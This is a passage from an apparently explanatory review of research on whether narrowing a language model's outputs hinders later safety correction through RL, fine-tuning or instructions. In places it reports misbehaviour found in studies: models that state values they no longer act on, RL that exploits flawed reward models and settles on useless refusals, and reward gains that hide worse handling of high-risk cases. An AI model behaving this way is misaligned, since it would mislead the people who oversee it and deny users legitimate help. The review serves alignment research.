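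The most direct experiment on resistance to bad rewards used Olmo 3. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a particular sentence did not bring it back once earlier training had suppressed it. They also tested a meaningless reward by giving every response a random score between 0 and 1. They ran this training from the base model, the model after SFT and the model after DPO, using 10,000 prompts split evenly between mathematics, coding and following instructions, with eight responses to each. Every 50 steps, they measured the model's entropy and the probability it assigned to a fixed set of responses it had written before the training.

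Entropy rose under training with random rewards, but each earlier stage of post-training delayed the rise, so it came latest in the model that had been through both SFT and DPO. In the SFT model, entropy jumped at around step 400, and scores in arithmetic, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed at the same time. A random reward favours no reply on average, but in each group some replies get higher rewards by chance, and training reinforces them. Clay and colleagues attribute the collapse to the broad range of prompts, over which this amounts to rewarding any response to anything and erases what the model has learned.

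Clay and colleagues had predicted this delay, reasoning that each stage lowers entropy and so makes the model harder to disrupt. However, SFT and DPO change much more than entropy, so the experiment does not show that lower entropy caused the delay. A random reward also differs from a flawed one, which consistently favours the same bad replies.

Narrowing that makes a model resist bad training may also make it resist good training. Suppose that training changes the logit of one reply, relative to the alternatives, by a small amount δ. The reply's probability then changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.24δ if p is 60% but only 0.029δ if p is 97%. This holds whether δ is positive or negative, and whether the reward behind it is sensible or not. A model that has narrowed onto the wanted reply therefore resists a bad reward for the same reason that a model stuck on the mildly bad reply resists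 a good one. The Olmo 3 experiment did not compare how quickly the three checkpoints learned from a useful reward, so it does not show how large this effect is in practice.

A model with low entropy could still be damaged. Clay and colleagues repeated the training on the SFT model with only 100 mathematics prompts. Entropy fell slightly, yet the model's GSM8K score dropped from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following fell only two or three points. A developer who monitored entropy alone would have missed the damage. In contrast, a Qwen model already strong in mathematics improved when trained with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts. Clay and colleagues conclude that such training makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give, whether right or wrong.

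### Behaviour the model never learned

Narrowing a trained model makes a behaviour rare but may leave the ability behind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often suppresses abilities without removing them. If the model never learned the behaviour, there is nothing to unlearn or to come back later. The evidence for this part of the case comes mostly from pretraining, so it concerns narrowing what a model learns rather than narrowing its answers later.

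An early demonstration came from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters each, on 3.32 billion tokens of text or code, aiming to keep the models from producing offensive language, personal information or badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated the training data, and the researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that used the ratings. One method, filtering, discarded the worst documents and repeated the rest to make up the number of tokens. Another, conditional training, kept the bad text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line. The researchers then started the finished model's output with the "good" marker.

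Conditional training gave the best overall results. On the offensive language task, it lowered the average toxicity score of 4,096 samples from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Conditional training, and to some extent filtering, produced less varied samples than ordinary pretraining, though neither caused a collapse.

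Korbak and colleagues also tested whether correcting a model late in training works as well as using conditional training from the start. They trained models normally on 50% or 90% of the data, then used conditional training for the rest. On personal information, where lower scores are better, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when it began halfway and 0.0023 when it began at 90%. The model conditionally trained from the start also went through ten rounds of red-teaming before its score was as bad as a fine-tuned model's after one round. They concluded that avoiding bad behaviour from the start works better than learning and then unlearning it. But models that began conditional training earlier also received more feedback in total, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to timing. It also leaves out RL, which they tried for the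 late correction but could not make competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

The success of conditional training weakens the case that a model should never learn bad behaviour. Models trained this way learn from offensive text, and they tend to produce such text when they start from the "bad" marker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that these models still acquire harmful knowledge, which a clever prompt might bring out.

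A newer technique has a similar weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a base model with 120 billion parameters a new token for a context in which an AI may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice within that context. Outside it, the model gave risky advice in about 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but never learned the token's meaning. Prompts that merely resembled those from the fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour, and the benefit did not reliably carry over to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

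### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering is a cleaner test because it keeps most of the unwanted material out of training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in one version a classifier reviewed some of those. The stricter version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. EleutherAI's accompanying post, also called *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model that has no information on how to make a bomb, which is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses to answer.

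Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtering still held up after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards that suppressed knowledge after pretraining had failed within a few hundred. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, but not the filtering.

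This durability could also hinder a developer who later decided that the model needed some of the missing biology, for example to help with vaccine research. The same fine-tuning that failed for an attacker would also fail for the developer. However, the filtered models could use information in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. Attackers who already have the information can also put it in a prompt.

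In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents gave a better trade-off between removing unwanted abilities and keeping wanted ones, and that filtering was more effective for larger models.

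Some developers already filter this way. According to OpenAI's description of its open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But filtering may become a disadvantage as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that with enough computing power, pretraining on unfiltered data may beat pretraining on carefully selected data, though it focuses on general performance rather than safety.

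Filtering seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from an earlier project, which had filtered out toxic and harmful text, did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, filtering could remove instructions for making a poison but not a habit of flattering users. Much of safety correction deals with tendencies, so the strongest results on filtering apply to only part of the problem.

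Two newer studies support this distinction. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied how much of pretraining used only safe text. After that phase, they also trained the models on refusals and on harmful text that another model had rewritten to explain the danger. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, and the models trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied fine-tuning on synthetic records of AI agents at work. Removing the harmful actions from the records did not prevent misalignment, apparently because traces of it remained throughout the rest of the data.

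### Teaching good behaviour early

If leaving out bad examples is not enough, developers can add good ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked models with 6.9 billion parameters to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about AI systems. The model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced this to 31%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. The difference lasted through fine-tuning with SFT and DPO. When the fine-tuned models were given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the one with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary pretraining.

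Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about AI systems that misbehave. Before post-training, this model chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model, but after both went through the same SFT and DPO, it chose the bad action less often. This result goes against the idea that it is best for a model never to learn bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that post-training may target a tendency more easily if the model has learned it clearly.

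There is also some direct evidence that early training can make later correction easier. Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended principles, then put it through alignment fine-tuning. The model was less misaligned than one given only the fine-tuning at every dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and it needed less fine-tuning data to reach a comparable result. This is probably the closest match to the claim that shaping a model early leaves less to correct, though the experiment did not measure whether the model's outputs had become narrower.

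Early training does not always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat Tice and colleagues' approach on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, the researchers added documents about good or bad AI behaviour, then used SFT and RL to train the model to reason. The documents about good behaviour helped on questions close to their content, but made no significant difference on average in more realistic tests where the model acted as an agent. On some tests, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

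A small amount of contrary data can reverse the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for trading ships. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter rather than maximise profit. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

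The same weakness made correction easier for a model whose early training had favoured profit: 164 examples that followed the charter cut its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. But a developer has to know that the model needs correcting. In conversation, the charter-trained model endorsed the charter about as often after the 164 profit examples as without them, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

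## Does low output diversity predict a weak response to later training?

If narrowing makes correction harder, a model with less varied outputs should gain less from later training. A clean test would narrow one model in stages, then give the version from each stage the same further training. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, came close to this test with two code-writing models.

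### Longer fine-tuning before the same RL

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions. They saved the model after 1.0, 1.9, 2.9, 3.8 and 5.8 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the examples). Next, they trained each saved model for 400 steps of GRPO on about 1,100 other problems, sampling eight programs per problem and rewarding only those that passed every unit test. They ran all of this with three random seeds, and did the same with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at four of the five fine-tuning lengths.

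Every 50 steps of RL, they tested the models on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a standard coding test, with 20 attempts at each. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. A final test used 128 attempts at each problem. The table gives averages over the three seeds, with entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| SFT length in epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Final test: pass@10 before RL | Final test: pass@10 after RL |
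|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| Qwen, 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek, 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
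| DeepSeek, 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The Qwen model with the longest SFT had the lowest entropy and the highest pass@1 before RL, but it reached the lowest peak during RL. Developers commonly choose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, which here would have been the worst starting point for RL.

Pass@1 during RL followed the same pattern. The model with the shortest SFT stayed between 0.28 and 0.34 throughout, while the one with the longest had fallen to 0.02 by step 200. Pass@1 is closer to the goal of a safety correction, since a developer wants every reply to be safe rather than one in ten.

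The DeepSeek models showed no such effect. Their entropy also fell with longer SFT, but RL improved all four slightly, and their final performance was similar.

### Groups with nothing to compare

Aphale and Liu explain the difference through the GRPO group. If each of g attempts succeeds with probability p, the share of successes s has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/g. The rewards within a group have variance s(1 − s), and averaging this over many groups gives

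E[s] − E[s²] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

This is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1. The chance that all g rewards in a group are equal is (1 − p)ᵍ + pᵍ. For groups of eight, this chance exceeds one half when p is below 0.083. The threshold is 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32, so doubling the group size roughly halves it.

The Qwen model with the longest SFT started RL with p at 0.187, where about 19% of groups are uniform. By step 200, p had fallen to 0.020 and 85% of groups were uniform. The DeepSeek models started with p at 0.351 or higher, where no more than about 3% of groups are uniform. On this account, learning stops because a narrow model writes eight nearly identical programs that all fail.

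This explains the model's decline less well than its failure to recover. Its score fell from 0.187 to 0.085 in the first 50 steps, before the model had crossed the threshold. A uniform group also provides no learning signal, so it does not itself damage the model. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) caused the remaining damage, but they did not test this separately. They also measured p on the test problems, whereas the learning signal depends on p for the training problems.

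The model with the longest SFT started with the highest expected reward variance within a group, 0.133 compared with 0.112 for the shortest, because p(1 − p) grows with p below one half. Across the 15 Qwen runs, peak pass@10 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with starting variance and +0.69 with starting entropy. If Razin and colleagues' bound on the gradient fully explained these results, the correlation with variance should have been positive. The starting variances were so similar that they probably mattered little. The runs differed in how quickly the variation disappeared once RL began, and low entropy may have been an early sign that it would disappear quickly.

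### How much the experiment can support

This experiment measured entropy only on the first token of the reply, which is a poor measure of how varied the programs are. Entropy also did not track the RL results exactly. After 3.8 epochs of SFT, the Qwen model had higher entropy than after 1.9 or 2.9, yet it did worse under RL. The results did follow SFT length exactly, getting worse as SFT got longer, but longer SFT changes much more than diversity. It can also overfit the network to its examples or make the weights harder to change.

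Two attempted fixes failed, each tested with one seed. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the peak from 0.527 to 0.461. Label smoothing trains a model to keep a little probability on every token in the vocabulary. It raised pass@1 before RL to 0.600, by far the best of any Qwen model, but pass@10 then peaked at only 0.214 during RL.

Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient, because smoothing puts the added probability on irrelevant tokens. Their theoretical explanation also implies that smoothing lowers the chance of a correct answer, but the measured success rate rose to 0.600. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups would have the same reward for every answer. This model therefore had high entropy and plenty of variation in reward, so RL must have failed for some other reason, which the experiment does not identify.

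The final test weakens the main result. All five Qwen models had a lower pass@10 after RL than before it, and the gap between the shortest and longest SFT was 0.044 instead of 0.325. With 40 problems, a gap of 0.044 is less than two problems. More attempts make the estimate of pass@10 more precise but don't change its expected value, so they can't explain why the shortest-trained model scored so much lower on the final test than during training. In one seed, that model had stayed within 5% of its peak of 0.824 until training ended. The direction of the effect is the same on the final test, since pass@10 fell by 0.148 after RL for the longest-trained model and by 0.067 for the shortest-trained one, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

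The DeepSeek results also count against a simple rule that low entropy predicts a weak response to RL. After 5.8 epochs, the DeepSeek model had lower entropy than the best Qwen starting point (0.185 compared with 0.227), and RL still improved it. DeepSeek-Coder is larger and more capable, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but a model with low entropy seems able to improve under RL if its success rate is high.

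### Does entropy set a ceiling?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, calls entropy the most useful diagnostic there is and computes it in one line of code per position. The best-known argument for watching it comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models, with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Without any measure to preserve entropy, it fell almost to zero, and the score R on held-out problems followed a simple curve:

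R = −a·exp(H) + b

H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and the score reaches its maximum, b − a. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the final score to within about two percentage points.

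Aphale and Liu cite this work as showing that a model's *initial* entropy determines its ceiling, but the formula has no term for initial entropy. Suppose a is 0.2 and entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The score rises by 0.12 and can rise another 0.04 before entropy reaches zero. A model that starts at an entropy of 0.2 on the same curve can gain only 0.04, but its score starts 0.12 higher, so it reaches the same ceiling. The formula would support the case against narrowing only if earlier training changed a and b for the worse. Cui and colleagues followed entropy within each run and did not compare differently narrowed versions of one model. They also warn that the formula may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns.

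The researchers then changed the training to limit the influence of the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software, the better of two such methods raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. So the performance ceiling can rise if training preserves more of the model's output diversity.

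Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that entropy is a poor proxy for performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that level, while accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising. A model can therefore improve without a lasting drop in entropy.

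Jin and colleagues also found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy varied by test. It was −0.89 for coding, +0.63 for following instructions, +0.42 for one mathematics competition and close to zero for the four other mathematics tests. Training on about 600 problems instead of 17,000 lowered entropy but gave comparable scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) asks whether entropy affects performance at all, and reports that other researchers have improved performance by minimising it.

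The evidence from Jin and colleagues agrees with Cui and colleagues on one point. The run without the bonus lost its entropy quickly, improved fast at first, and then levelled off below the run that kept its entropy. Low entropy was also associated with overconfidence. After ordinary GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed.

Neither group then trained its models on a new task, which would more closely resemble a later correction. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, and report that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods remained trainable in new environments. They also found that entropy over all of training predicted accuracy better than entropy at the end. Runs that differed only in the last few steps performed about equally, while runs that lost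 their entropy early did worse. This fits the Qwen results, in which the starting snapshot was less informative than measurements from early RL. However, methods that preserve entropy also change which replies training reinforces, so the benefit may not come from diversity itself.

### Total and relevant variation

Yu and colleagues' formula separates uncertainty about success from the variety within successes and failures, and the second part can be far larger. If a 400-token reply averages 0.3 bits of entropy per token, its total entropy is 120 bits. Whether the reply is safe or unsafe accounts for at most one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. The other 119 or more come from variation in how the model words its safe and unsafe replies. Halving the total to 60 bits could therefore leave the uncertainty about safety unchanged or remove it completely.

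The variation that matters for later training is variation in the behavior that training is meant to correct. In RL, this is the reward variance, which is p(1 − p) if each reply scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Total output entropy limits this variance. A reply determines its own score, so the scores cannot have more entropy than the replies, and the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is at least 4p(1 − p) bits. The reward variance is therefore at most a quarter of the total entropy in bits. This limit only matters for a model that gives almost the same reply, word for word, every time, and it has no practical effect at 60 or 120 bits of entropy.

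Entropy also varies within a reply. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a Qwen model solved mathematics problems, words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", had higher entropy than other words. Entropy was also higher in sentences where the model checked its own work and in sentences unlike those the base model usually wrote. If narrowing removes the alternatives at these points, the model loses whole lines of reasoning as well as synonyms.

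Even the direction in which entropy moves depends on what training has to correct. Cui and colleagues show that reinforcing a reply that is already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives the exact condition for an idealised form of RL: entropy rises at first if the better strategies start out less probable, and falls only later. (This is Yinuo Liu, not Aphale's co-author.)

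The model that has narrowed onto the mildly bad medicine reply is a case of this kind. To reach the wanted reply, it has to pass through a point where the two replies are equally likely, and entropy there is at least one bit, up from 0.20. In mathematics, where correct answers are often already among the most likely, entropy tends to fall as the model improves. If training successfully corrected an entrenched fault, entropy would at first rise as the model improved.

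The rest of the variation may still be useful. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one able to solve some prompts, no update can raise average success without lowering success on at least one prompt. The shares of all strategies add up to one, so if one grows, another must shrink, and success falls on the prompts that depend on it. (The result does not hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt.) Here too, training may discard strategies that would score better under a later standard, and nobody can measure variation against a reward that does not exist yet. This is the best reason to care about total diversity, although it does not show which part to keep.

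When a developer can already specify a correction, it is better to measure how likely the model is to produce a wanted reply, and how that probability changes in the first steps of training, than to measure entropy. Low entropy can be a sign that the probability may soon fall, but it is not a substitute for measuring the probability itself.

 

### Correction by instruction

Developers can also correct a model without training it, by telling it in the prompt how to behave. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether narrowing weakens this kind of correction. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each value. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini,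 Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RL from human feedback on Llama-3.1.

Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions within a small fraction of the first epoch, and at that point they were still fairly easy to steer with prompts. With more training, they increasingly gave the trained answer even when the prompt described the opposite value and told them to follow it. They also became harder to steer on topics left out of the training. The same happened later in training when the models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

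When Dierking and colleagues asked which of the two answers matched a given value, the models failed on most of the questions where steering had also failed, so they were mostly not refusing to comply. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama models that they could hardly steer on these recognition questions, covering both sides. Success at both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models still mostly favored one side by default.

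A model that gives nearly uniform answers by default can therefore respond to instructions either very badly or very well. Default diversity was about equally low before and after the repair, so it could not have predicted the difference. The recognition questions were worded like the steering prompts, which may explain some of the improvement. The questions also concerned matters of legitimate disagreement, and a model might respond differently to an instruction about a dangerous request. Still, one-sided training weakened correction by instruction in these experiments, and a developer who tested only the default answers would not have noticed.

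### The closest evidence from safety training

Almost all the other evidence in this dispute comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied safety directly in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO on harmful requests, rewarding safe replies. All the replies were unsafe in half of the groups of eight. On the hardest requests, the rate of unsafe replies stayed high while their variety in meaning increased.

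Their explanation involves the entropy bonus that developers add to encourage exploration. If all the replies the model can reach are unsafe and score the same, only this bonus and the penalty for moving away from the starting model affect training. The optimal distribution is then the starting distribution raised to a power α below 1 and rescaled. If α is one half, two unsafe replies with probabilities of 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. Total variation grows while relevant variation stays at zero, so the model becomes more diverse but no safer.

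Adding written safe answers to training raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 24% to 50%. Three existing methods for restoring the training signal in uniform groups did no better than plain GRPO on average. This suggests that the models lacked safe replies to learn from, and that rescaling the rewards of unsafe replies could not make up for that lack.

Besides missing variation, flaws in the learned reward model could explain why RL does badly here. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) also found that training on a model's own samples worked poorly for safety, especially with GRPO, but attributed this to such flaws. RL may exploit them and settle on useless refusals. Adding preference data from outside the model helped in that study too, so the success of outside data is consistent with both explanations.

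### A test that would settle the point

No published experiment seems to have varied how narrow a model is and then measured how well a safety correction works. Chen and colleagues studied what happens during safety training but did not compare narrower and broader versions of the same starting model.

Such an experiment could fine-tune four versions of one base model for the same number of steps. The wanted reply to a set of risky questions would make up 20% of the training answers for two versions and 1% for the other two. In each pair, one version would train on thousands of different wordings and the other on a handful. This design separates relevant variation from total variation, and the equal training lengths remove the main confound in the Qwen experiment. After fine-tuning, the researchers would need to measure how often each version gives the wanted reply and how varied its outputs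 are overall, because a model may not reproduce the proportions in its training data.

Each version would then go through the same correction with GRPO. The versions would be compared on how many sampled replies they need before 90% of their answers to unseen questions are the wanted ones, and on how often they refuse harmless requests. Using a few hundred test questions and at least five seeds would avoid the uncertainty that comes with 40 problems. Repeating the correction with SFT and with a written instruction would show whether any disadvantage is specific to RL.

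If only relevant variation matters, both versions that start at 20% should recover much faster than both that start at 1%. With groups of eight, about 83% of groups would contain both wanted and unwanted replies at the start for the 20% versions, compared with about 8% for the 1% versions. If total diversity matters in its own right, the versions with many wordings should recover faster at the same starting rate. That could happen with a scorer that gives partial credit, since varied wording would offer more small steps toward the wanted reply. It would be worth running the experiment with a scorer that gives partial credit and one that doesn't.

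## Can correction restore behaviour the model no longer produces?

The argument against narrowing assumes that correction can only select among replies the model already writes. This is true of rejection sampling but only partly true of RL, because a scorer that gives partial credit can lead a model step by step to a reply it has almost never written. SFT does not depend on the model's own replies, but it can fail for other reasons.

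### How much a model has to cover

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made the requirement for selection precise. They compare a model π̂ with a reference π that answers well, and define

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where x is a random prompt and y is a reply drawn from the reference. Cov_N is the share of the reference's replies to which the model gives at most 1/N of the reference's probability, so a high value means poor coverage. Suppose a developer draws about N replies per prompt from the model and keeps the best. Chen and colleagues prove that the success rate then falls short of the reference's by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for picking the best of N replies, which is how rejection sampling obtains its training examples. For GRPO they go no further than noting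 that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Coverage can be poor even if the wanted reply is common on average. For example, one model might give the wanted reply 20% of the time on 90% of prompts, but only once in 10,000 samples on the rest. Another might give it 5% of the time on every prompt. The first model has the higher average, 18%. But if a developer draws 100 replies per prompt and has a perfect scorer, they will find no wanted reply on about 10% of prompts for the first model and 0.6% for the second. A safety team that can only score outputs should therefore measure how often the model gives the wanted reply on each type of request.

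Fitting the training data more closely does not guarantee better coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models kept moving closer to the data distribution, but their coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore keep one that is harder to correct by selection.

### Setting the starting probability

Clay and colleagues tested the principle by changing how often a model produced one sentence, a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four Qwen models on film quotations, with that sentence as 20% of the examples, and trained another copy to make the sentence as improbable as possible. They then applied RL that rewarded only replies containing the exact sentence, with a deduction for rambling, and measured the results on 10,000 samples.

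| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | Trained on the target, before RL | Trained on the target, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four suppressed copies started at zero and stayed there.

The comparisons within each row are the most informative because both copies come from the same model. In three of the four rows, brief fine-tuning on the target turned failure into near-perfect success. The 3.52% and 0.48% starting rates come from different models, so we can't infer a threshold between them. The largest model never wrote the sentence and learned nothing, so size did not make up for missing coverage.

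Qwen3-1.7B may have been closer to success than its final 10% suggests. According to the earlier equation for two behaviours under the ordinary gradient, reaching 50% takes about six times as long from 0.48% as from 3.52%. But a model that starts at 0.48% has used 94% of that time when it reaches 10%. A team that can only score outputs should therefore be cautious about abandoning a run like this one.

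A reply that never appears in 10,000 samples may still have a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so heavier sampling might sometimes find it. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits correction. If the wanted reply scores 1 and all others score 0, even perfect RL can only multiply the odds of that reply by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which would raise a reply from one in a thousand to 96%, but from one in a million to only 2%. A weaker penalty would allow a larger rise, but it would also give the model more freedom to change in unintended ways.

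### Partial credit

In a second experiment, Clay and colleagues used a competition problem where the task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both are zero at (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

With the all-or-nothing reward, only the answer 117 earned credit. For the partial-credit reward, another language model checked each solution for five steps. Setting up the factorisation earned 0.05, and so did finding how x and y relate in each case. Applying the limits of ±100 earned 0.10, counting the pairs in one case 0.15, and subtracting the shared pair 0.25. Later steps earned more so that the model would not stop at the easy ones. A final answer of 118, which comes from forgetting the shared pair, earned 0.6, and 117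 earned 1.

The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. A copy that had first trained on the correct solution went from 26.6% to about 86% with either reward. For this problem, partial credit for intermediate steps worked at least as well as first training on a written solution.

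Partial credit raised the suppressed copy's average reward to about 0.6, which is the reward for 118 and also the total for completing all five steps, but the copy still never gave the right answer. It had apparently relearned nearly everything else. No reward lies between 0.6 and 1, so only the correct answer could earn more. A safety correction could stall in the same way. If a scorer gives credit for mentioning the risks of a double dose and for suggesting a pharmacist, the model may learn to do both and still recommend doubling the dose.

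Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never produces at the start. But in all their successes, the model already produced the behaviour at a measurable rate. For the film quotation, they gave replies partial credit, with more for those that differed from the target by fewer characters. This raised the rate from 0.48% to 48.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.31% to 7.0% in Qwen2-1.5B, but Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. The mathematics result is also limited, because they trained and tested on the same single problem. So there is good evidence that partial credit works for rare behaviour, but only weak evidence that it works for behaviour the model never produces.

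Medical conversations are closer to safety correction than film quotations are. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and then choose an action. When they rewarded only the final action, the average reward often rose while the model asked fewer questions and failed on rare high-risk cases. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition improved results on unseen diagnostic cases across three training runs.

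Another experiment used biased fine-tuning data that left a gap in how a model handled a rare high-risk case. RL did not reliably repair the gap, even when the model could still produce the missing action. In a separate test, SFT had already taught the model to gather information carefully. RL then raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but its handling of high-risk cases got worse. The diagnostic test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Even so, a team relying on scores would have seen the average rise in the runs that made the model more dangerous.

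### Examples from outside the model

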